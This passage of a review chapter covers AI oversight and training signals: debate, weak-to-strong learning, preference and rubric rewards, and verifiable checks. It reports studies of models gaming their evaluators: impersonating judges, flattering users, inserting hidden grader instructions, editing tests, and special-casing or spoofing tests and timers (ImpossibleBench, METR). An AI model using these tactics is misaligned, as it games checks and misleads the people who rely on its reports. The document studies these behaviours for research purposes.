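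Outside mathematics, the method rests on Irving and colleagues' central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as something to test by experiment, and they see several ways it could fail. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A liar might also exploit the honest side's ignorance. Bob can refute a false count of primes because he knows which half is wrong. In a long scientific argument, however, a liar could divide a false claim into so many steps that the honest side knows one of them is wrong but cannot find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

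#### Experiments with judges

Irving and colleagues first tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs that could see the whole image argued for different digits, one of them truthfully, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The truthful program won 88.9% of the time. The rules favoured honesty because neither program could misreport a pixel and the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start. When the liar could change its claim, the truthful program won 74.4% of the time.

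Later experiments used language models and gave mixed results. Debate tended to help when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and helped less when the judge had the same information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested judges without hiding any text from them. Across five experiments, 507 people judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change.

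This is good evidence that debate corrects mistaken beliefs, since Carro and colleagues designed the study so that about half the judges began with a false idea of the topic. But random guessing would score 50%, so a training signal that is right 57.6% of the time is still poor. Combining several people's judgements in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. There was also some evidence against the central claim, because in some panels of similar judges who discussed the question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority did. The pattern reversed in more diverse panels.

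AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. Elasky and colleagues found a possible reason for such differences. They had weaker models judge stronger ones on programming and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with each proposed answer. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over hearing only the proposer in three of five pairings, and made no difference in the other two. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge mostly summarised its objections without testing them.

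Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer can check both conditions on tasks with known answers before relying on a critic.

#### Training by debate

Debate is meant for training, where the debaters adapt to the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested debate in training at Google DeepMind, using RLAIF, in which an AI system supplies the feedback instead of people. One model learned to play both sides, solving mathematics problems as Alice and criticising the solutions as Bob. A weaker model, which did not change during training, voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. The researchers had the correct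 answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the 4.7-point gap between training without Bob and training on the correct answers. Accuracy with Bob also stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

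Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. In early runs Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also prevented Bob from explaining subtle errors fully. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because only votes against Alice earned a reward. With an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solutions. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Their result is the best evidence so far that debate can improve training, but it comes from mathematics problems that each have one right answer.

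### Learning from a weaker teacher

Amplification and debate try to produce better judgements. Weak-to-strong training accepts poor ones and relies on what the model being trained already knows. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested it at OpenAI, with a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a teacher about as capable as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on correct labels. The teacher then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and a much stronger student, GPT-4, trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct labels. They measured the result as

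share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the strong model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the strong model. A student that copied its teacher exactly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the training objective included an extra term that encouraged confident predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task that matters most for training on human judgement, simple training recovered only about 10%.

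Burns and colleagues argue that the strong model already learned in pre-training what, for example, a polite sentence is, so the labels only need to indicate which of its abilities to use. Other researchers have looked for conditions under which a student does not copy its teacher's errors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three from earlier work: a student with more capacity than the teacher, a stronger penalty on complicated solutions, and training that stops early. It adds a case where the student has none of these advantages but trains on too few examples to reproduce the teacher exactly. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026), Oliveira and Paquette found that in a simple kind of network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, in which case reducing the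 teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. They also found conditions under which the student does not improve on the teacher at all.

The method assumes that the student will generalise past its teacher's errors, but whether it does depends on the kind of error. If a teacher mislabels 20% of answers at random, no simple rule predicts the mistakes, and the student does best by learning the truth. If the teacher approves every answer that cites statistics, the rule "correct, or cites statistics" fits the labels better than the truth does, and a capable student can learn it. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' 2024 study made the second kind of mistake. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people judge, which would make human errors easier to copy than a small model's. They also note that their strong models had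 been trained on human writing about the abilities they were tested on. Abilities beyond any human's may be harder to draw out.

Two lines of work from 2026 report much better figures. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's labels is right, based on the teacher's internal workings. The student then learns only from the labels that score highest. But the developer needs examples with known correct labels to train that network.

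In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. On a dataset of chat preferences, with a small teacher and student, two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered at best 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. When the team tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was only half a point, which was within the noise. The team had tried only one simple way of asking the model for its own judgements, and suspects that this did not draw them out well enough.

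The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that checked them against the correct labels and returned the share recovered. That score guided the search, but it could be calculated only because someone knew the answers. On a task that nobody can judge, a developer cannot calculate the score or tell which of the student's disagreements with its teacher are improvements.

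## What is lost when a model is trained to win approval?

People can usually tell a good answer to an everyday request from a bad one, at least roughly, even when no program can. Developers turn this judgement into a training signal in four main ways, each of which captures only part of it. They train the model to copy what people wrote or did, ask people which of two answers is better, have another AI model make that comparison using written principles, or have a model mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that request.

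| Training signal | What the developer records | What the training program computes | What drops out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | What a person wrote or did | How probable the model made it | Whether it was a good thing to do, and how much a mistake would matter |
| Preferences | Which of two answers a person chose | One score per answer that predicts such choices | The person's reasons, and whether either answer was good enough |
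| AI feedback | Which answer a model chose, given written principles | The same kind of score | Whatever the principles omit or the model misreads |
| Rubric | Which criteria a model ticked | The weighted share of points earned | Whatever has no criterion |

### Copying people

Pre-training is imitation on a huge scale, in which the model learns to give a high probability to whatever word a person wrote next. This teaches it to continue text, which is different from answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1, before any post-training, named George W. Bush, then rambled on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3, which had gone through post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his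 two terms and stopped. Post-training usually starts with more imitation, this time of selected answers. The recipes Lambert describes use about ten thousand to a million of them.

Imitation rewards a model for predicting people well, regardless of what would happen if someone acted on the prediction. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyse this in their self-driving model, which imitates human drivers. On a wide road, some drivers keep slightly left and others slightly right, and both are fine. The model has to spread its probability over many paths, and it scores slightly better the more closely that spread matches what drivers happen to do. It can make small gains like this in almost every scene, while hazards are rare.

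Suppose one scene in 100,000 contains an obstacle that every human driver steers round. Model A gives steering round it and hitting it a probability of 0.5 each, while Model B gives steering round it 0.99. With the logarithmic loss that the spam filter used, A's loss in each such scene is 0.69 and B's is 0.01, which makes A's average loss higher by about 0.000007. If A's loss on ordinary driving is lower by 0.001 per scene, that gain is about 150 times the penalty for its 50% chance of hitting the obstacle, so anyone choosing by average imitation loss would choose A.

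A model that copied people perfectly would also copy their bad habits. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention drivers who roll through stop signs, where the law requires a full stop.

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022) shows the same weakness in a model trained on more than 100,000 miles of real urban driving and tested on scenes sorted by the likelihood of a collision. Imitation alone did well on the easy scenes, but adding reinforcement learning with simple rewards cut failures on the hardest scenes by more than 38%.

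Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single proxy with many requirements, each with its own loss, set of situations and threshold for "good enough". Training minimises the share of requirements the model fails. Once the model imitates ordinary driving well enough to pass that threshold, imitating it better doesn't reduce this share and cannot make up for hitting obstacles. The requirement to avoid hazards can also count heavily even if hazards are rare. Developers can hold some requirements back from training and test the model on them, as they do with examples. Someone still has to choose requirements that capture what people want, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave as an open problem.

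### Learning from comparisons

Choosing the better of two answers is often easier than writing a good one. The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula that gives each answer a score r and assumes that

probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If the scores are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. With equal scores it is 0.5.

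A *reward model* learns to produce these scores. It is usually a language model with a small added final layer that outputs one number for a question and its answer. For each recorded choice, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the answer with score 2, and 1.31 if they chose the other. This is the logistic loss from the spam filter, with the difference between the two scores in place of the margin. Training therefore raises the scores of chosen answers and lowers those of rejected ones.

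In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) reported that reward models in practice often predicted at most 60–75% of the human choices held back from training. Part of the shortfall comes from mistakes by the people choosing. If each of them is right about 82% of the time, like the two experts in the earlier example, even a reward model that always picked the better answer would match only about 82% of their choices.

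The formula discards useful information as well as noise. Adding 10 to the scores of both answers leaves the probability unchanged, so the comparisons do not show whether either answer was acceptable. A choice between two dangerous pieces of medical advice looks the same in the data as a choice between two excellent ones. The formula also assumes that one ranking lies behind all the choices. For the hiring panel whose majority preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, the best-fitting scores are all equal, as if the panel had no preferences. The data also do not show whether a person chose an answer because it was correct, clear, long or flattering.

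### Staying close to the starting model

The language model then trains to raise the reward model's score. Left to itself, it could drift to strange text that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers usually subtract a penalty:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL term is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the new model's probabilities for its answers have moved from the starting model's. The coefficient β sets the penalty for each unit of movement.

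Suppose the starting model answers a question frankly 90% of the time and with flattery 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the frank answer 1 and the flattering one 3. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Flattery makes up 14% of answers at β = 5, 45% at β = 1 and 86% at β = 0.5.

The penalty limits the size of the change whether or not it is an improvement. The numbers would be the same if the answer scoring 3 really were the better one. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) also points out that staying close to the starting model guarantees little on its own, because a small change can be enough to exploit an error close to that model's usual behaviour. A later section covers measurements of how far developers can optimise before quality falls.

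### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about a day.

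OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, which cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. One update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to the model's memory of past chats and the use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

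As an invented example, suppose the older signals take 0.2 points off a flattering answer, and the thumbs data add 0.5 points at a weight of one half, which comes to 0.25. The total reward for flattery rises from −0.2 to +0.05, so training switches from discouraging flattery to encouraging it, although no signal is broken and the old penalty is still there.

OpenAI's checks before the release missed the problem. Results on its standard tests of behaviour were generally good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong.

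The trial was unlikely to catch this fault because OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in such trials, so the update was judged partly by the quantity it had trained on. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published first, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI also promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the trial results look good. It had already stated the right goal in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy.

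Both accounts come from OpenAI, which describes its explanation in the longer one as an early assessment. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data plausibly contributed to the problem, but outsiders cannot measure how much because OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

### The reward as compression

Users can give a thumbs-up because an answer was correct or because it made them feel good, and a count of thumbs-ups doesn't record which. Wang and colleagues base a general account of reward hacking, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis, on this kind of information loss. What people want from an answer depends on many features, such as truth, tone and safety. The evaluator, whether a reward model, an AI judge or a test, reduces these to a score, so answers that differ in important ways can get the same one. In their example, a flawed evaluator scores a valid proof and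 a fabricated argument equally.

On one account, an approval score compresses the real goal and loses part of it. Training amplifies this loss by searching for whatever scores well, and a fake proof is often easier to produce than a real one. The model and the evaluator may also adapt to each other, which can leave them with shared blind spots. Features that are easy to measure, such as length, neat formatting and a confident tone, survive the compression, so training increases them.

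Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis that organises a survey's findings, but they go too far when they also call reward hacking an "inevitable consequence" of optimising through such a bottleneck. Wahi notes that compression alone does not prove that hacking must occur, because a single number can preserve the whole ordering that a task needs. The result of a game of Go, for example, captures everything that matters to someone who only wants to win. Reward hacking requires both an evaluator that omits or misjudges something important and a training method that can find and favour the answers where it does.

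*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a model judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + random noise

Random errors in a judge's ratings mostly average out over many answers. A bias that adds the same amount to every score is also harmless, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. A bias does damage when it depends on something the model can change. If a frank answer has a true quality of 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, but the judge adds 0.4 for flattery, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8, and training can keep increasing flattery as long as the judge rewards more of it.

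Wahi describes a working system in which an automatic process revised the model's instructions without retraining the model. One revision raised the share of the model's explanations that a model judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions included vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

The compression hypothesis is hard to refute as it stands, because anyone can describe a reward hack afterwards as exploiting something the score left out. Its most useful prediction is that a signal that captures more of the goal should be harder to hack. Written principles and rubrics are attempts to capture more of the goal.

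### Feedback from written principles

Anthropic introduced *constitutional AI*, in which people write a list of principles and an AI model judges answers against them. Lambert describes two stages. In the first, the model answers a request, criticises its answer against a principle such as "Is the answer truthful?" and rewrites it. After several rounds with different principles, developers train the model to imitate the final versions. In the second stage, a model reads a request, two answers and a principle, and picks the better answer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, just as they would use people's choices, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as before.

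People now contribute the principles instead of thousands of individual judgements. The feedback therefore takes less human work to produce, and what it is meant to encourage is public. But each comparison is still recorded as a single choice. In versions that pick a principle at random for each comparison, chance also settles conflicts between principles. If one principle favours a frank answer and another a gentle one, the reward model learns a compromise that depends on how often each was picked.

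The effect of the principles also depends on the model that applies them. Wang and colleagues describe the resulting target as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, so it has the same blind spots as that model. Judges of this kind can also be manipulated. In debate experiments at Google DeepMind, a model trained without a critic learned to impersonate its judge.

### Rubrics

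A rubric breaks a judgement into separate criteria. Lambert gives one for a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. Five of its ten criteria are hard rules, such as listing exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and the other five are softer, such as using engaging language and leaving out needless detail. Only one criterion mentions accuracy, and it mostly concerns clear organisation. An answer with five invented artefacts could satisfy the other nine.

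A model usually writes the rubric for each request, and another model decides which criteria an answer meets. The score is the share of the available points that the answer earns. Some criteria describe faults, and an answer earns those points by avoiding the fault. Suppose a patient wakes with headaches, and the rubric gives 5 points for advising a visit to a doctor, 3 for asking how long the headaches have lasted, and 2 for not suggesting an unsafe dose of painkillers. An answer that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 7 out of 10, and it would still score 7 if it included an invented statistic.

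In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI tested what happens when a model trains on such scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on medical and science questions. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but took no part in the training. In one medical run, the model that graded the answers agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria.

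The panel of three models then compared answers from before and after training. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but lower for factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02).

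The rubrics may explain this loss. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew longer and made more claims, including more false ones. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways an answer can mislead, so a rubric, like other lists of this kind, cannot be completed.

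This evidence for the cause is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. They also trained each set-up only once, and the judges that compared answers without a rubric were themselves models. Model judges tend to favour long answers, though, so their preference for the shorter ones here is more convincing. A better grader roughly halved the loss of overall quality in the medical runs and cut it by more in the science runs, but judges without the rubric did not prefer the trained model in any of the four main runs.

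Other studies found further gaps between rubric scores and quality:

- Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted errors into medical answers, with clinicians checking that the errors were realistic, and found kinds that the rubric scores did not register. More specific rubrics were better at separating correct answers from false ones. Criteria aimed at particular errors, and automatic checks against outside sources, caught some of the rest.
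- *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that won points by declaring that they were correct. When a judge had to quote the text that earned each point, and ignore such claims, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. At one stage of training, all eight answers to the same question got full marks for 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric gave the model no direction in which to improve.
- *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026), a review, reports an experiment in which answers contained hidden instructions to the grader. The attacks worked 56.9% of the time on average.

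### Do model graders agree with experts?

Model graders come close to experts when judging single criteria. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, compared GPT-4.1's grading with physicians' on 60,896 examples. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did at least as well as the average physician in five of seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) checked two graders against doctors on 200 items using F1, a score that is lowered by both missed and false ticks and equals 1 when there are none. The small grader used in training scored 0.81 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.85.

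In law, *LexRubric* (2026) found that a model agreed with each of three legal experts on 79% of items on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

Model judges agree less with experts when the experts rely on something that the rubric does not state. Someone who marks essays by language learners may take "excellent" to mean excellent for a learner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that on such criteria even the best model judges differed from the human raters, and in the same direction as one another. The study did not establish whether the models were reading the words too literally, sharing habits from training or avoiding top marks. Clearer wording may not solve this, since *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026)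 found that it made model judges agree more with one another but not with people.

Disagreement among experts can also disappear. In a Thai bar exam study covered by the legal review, three examiners disagreed on a point that the marking rules did not settle. Of 26 model judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's reading, although it was defensible.

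#### Criteria or overall judgement?

A grader can apply every criterion correctly and still measure quality poorly. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two grading methods using practising lawyers. For each of 30 realistic legal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three levels of quality, set by changing its instructions. Lawyers scored some of the work against rubrics written by legal experts and compared other pieces in pairs. The rank correlation between the intended order and the order given by the lawyers' judgments was 0.908 for the comparisons and 0.150 for the rubrics, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The comparisons also took less than half the time.

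Single comparisons were much less accurate than the near-perfect ranking, which came from pooling about 50 comparisons per task. A lawyer's comparison favoured the piece that was meant to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores and 50% for a coin toss. The result also depends on assuming that the three sets of instructions reflect the true order of quality, and on one collection of rubrics. The legal review mentions a study of American exams in which a judge that compared answers using a rubric did no better than ordinary rubric marking.

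The lawyers' results favour comparisons, the older kind of signal, but that does not make comparisons safe to train on. They capture qualities that experts recognise but never write down, along with anything else that sways the person choosing, which seems to have included flattery in April 2025.

#### Agreement before and after training

Most of these studies check graders on answers from models that never trained against that grader. Mahmoud and colleagues show how much this matters. Their weaker grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria when it marked the original model's answers, about the same as the agreement between the model and the experts in *LexRubric*. They then trained the model against this grader and, every 25 steps, checked the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. All three panel members rejected 39% of those credits at the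 first check and 65% by the end. In science the figure rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

The two graders made the same kinds of mistake, but the weaker one made about seven times as many. In a third of the mistakes, the grader gave credit to an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. In another fifth, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the specific claim the criterion required. An answer that mentions every topic but makes few specific claims can collect many undeserved points this way. Experts who check a grader only on ordinary answers will see few of these mistakes, because the original model was not rewarded for writing that way.

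## What is lost when a model is trained to pass automatic checks?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on the results of a *verifier*, a program that checks outputs automatically. This leaves much less room for persuasion than approval training does, because flattery and a confident tone don't raise a program's score on a test suite. But RLVR rewards only what the verifier can check.

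### How a check becomes a reward

Developers collect tasks that come with an automatic check, such as mathematics questions with known answers or programming problems with tests. The verifier gives each of the model's attempts a reward, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. In a common form of the method, each attempt then changes the weights in proportion to

(reward − average reward) × slope of the attempt's log-probability

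If three of eight attempts pass, as in the earlier example, the average reward is 0.375, so each passing attempt gets an upward push of 0.625 and each failing one a downward push of 0.375. Suppose one of the three passing programs just looks up the expected output for each test input instead of solving the problem. Its reward is also 1, so training strengthens it as much as the other two.

Wang and colleagues point out that mathematics checkers have the same weakness when they compare only final answers, because a lucky guess gets the same score as a sound derivation.

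The less often honest attempts succeed, the faster a shortcut spreads. In a simplified model, each round of training multiplies each strategy's share of attempts by e^(its pass rate) and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. If looking up the expected outputs passes 95% of the time and honest programming passes 30% of the time, the odds of the shortcut against honest work grow by a factor of e^0.65, or about 1.9, per round. A shortcut that starts at 1% of attempts then overtakes honest work in the eighth round. If honest programming passes 90% of the time, this takes 92 rounds. Shortcuts therefore spread fastest on hard tasks, where developers most want progress.

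Relying on automatic checks also favours goals that someone has already made checkable. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster version of part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features to leave out, define when two labels count as equal, and require a speed-up of at least 5,000 times on a stated kind of input. A colleague would be more likely to say "this is too slow, can you fix it?" Cognition, which sells a coding assistant, reports that models have become very good at following careful specifications but still struggle to infer what a user has not stated.

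A complete check, on the other hand, lets training go beyond what people know. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2016 match in which the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line of the board that players learn to make only on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game. A reward for winning did not discourage the move, as a reward based on expert approval might well have done.

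### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

In the running example, a coding assistant's real goal is to write a change that maintainers will be glad they kept. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares that goal with test results. METR, which evaluates AI systems, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, whose own developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each task without seeing the tests, which the human author of the original change had written.

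The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of its changes, and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood:

| Problem | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed the tests (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
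| Formatting or similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other faults of quality | 64% | 50% |

Changes that passed the tests tended to have a working core function but otherwise differed little from those that failed. Only four changes passed, however, so each one shifts that group's percentages by 25 points. METR estimated that the four would need an average of 26 minutes of repair, about a third of the time a person took to do the whole task. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and the model dates from early 2025.

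METR (2026) answered the objection about reviewers with a later blind review by four maintainers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. The maintainers also reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Most of these changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark built from real bug reports. To allow for the maintainers' strictness, METR divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model at 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were untidy, some broke other code, and some did not fix the reported bug.

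Failing the tests was far more informative than passing them. When the maintainers read a sample of failed changes covering 27 bug reports, they found only one report where the tests had rejected a valid change. But if a developer trained a model on these tests, about half of the rewards would go to changes that a maintainer would send back.

METR does not regard the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance as a fixed limit on what models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise a change after review. METR also found that test scores were rising about 10 points a year faster than maintainers' acceptance rates, but this difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that led the field when they were released.

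#### Newer models and a stricter grade

FrontierCode 2.0, the October 2026 version of the benchmark that Cognition builds with maintainers, grades more of what maintainers care about. A solution that fails any of a task's blocking criteria scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets. The tasks involve larger changes and more blocking criteria than in earlier versions, and they put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, the solution should fix both.

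| Model | Score on FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall from its score on version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 points |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, according to *全球最强 AI 模型*, a Chinese news report on its release from IT之家. A model that meets the blocking criteria on 60% of tasks and earns 82% of the points on those tasks would get about the same score, so 49.1% is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. Still, even the strongest models lose about half the available credit on this kind of work.

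The benchmark's preparation also shows that merging is itself a proxy for code quality. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because audits kept finding subtle errors in the merged code. One automated audit found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers. Training directly on FrontierCode's criteria would bring the same difficulties as training on any other rubric.

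### What models do when the tests are wrong

Tests can be wrong as well as incomplete. When they are wrong, a model has to choose between passing them and doing the task as described. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) forces this choice by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and using a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written description. One task is to count the integers in a range that meet certain conditions. The right answer for one input is 2, but the altered test requires 3.

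In the *one-off* version of a task, a single expected value in the tests is wrong, and in the *conflicting* version, the tests require two incompatible results for the same case. Zhong and colleagues told each model to follow the task description and not to change the tests. A correct program always fails these tests, so any pass is a cheat, and they call the pass rate the cheating rate. For the tasks from SWE-bench, they also confirmed that the original human solution failed the altered tests, and discarded tasks where it passed.

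GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench, which involve many files, but on only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench, which are short and self-contained. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, against instructions. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. Some programs returned an object that counts as equal to anything. Others counted how often the test had called them and gave a different answer the second time, which satisfies two contradictory tests. Making the tests read-only prevents a model from editing them but does not prevent either of these tricks.

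Changing the instructions or the surroundings had large effects on some models and small ones on others. These are the cheating rates on conflicting tasks:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, short problems | o3 | over 85% | 33% |
| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
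| Stricter instructions, SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call a person, SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call a person, SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strictest instructions were to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. The option to stop had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. When models could resubmit up to ten times and see which tests had failed, their average pass rate on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and their cheating rate on the tasks whose tests contradicted the description rose from 33% to 38%. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

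I would not read these percentages as the rate of cheating in everyday work, because most real tasks, unlike these impossible ones, can be passed honestly. The loosest instructions also told the model both to follow the description and to "pass all tests". These conflicted when a test was wrong, so a model that special-cased the test was arguably following one of its instructions. The rates under the strict instructions are harder to excuse, because the model had permission to stop.

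Models also cheat on tasks that they could attempt honestly. In June 2025, METR reported that o3 gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, compared with 0.7% on a larger set of software tasks. METR thought this was probably because the model could see the scoring code on RE-Bench. Zhong and colleagues cite one case in which the model tried to trick the scoring program by replacing the function that measures time.

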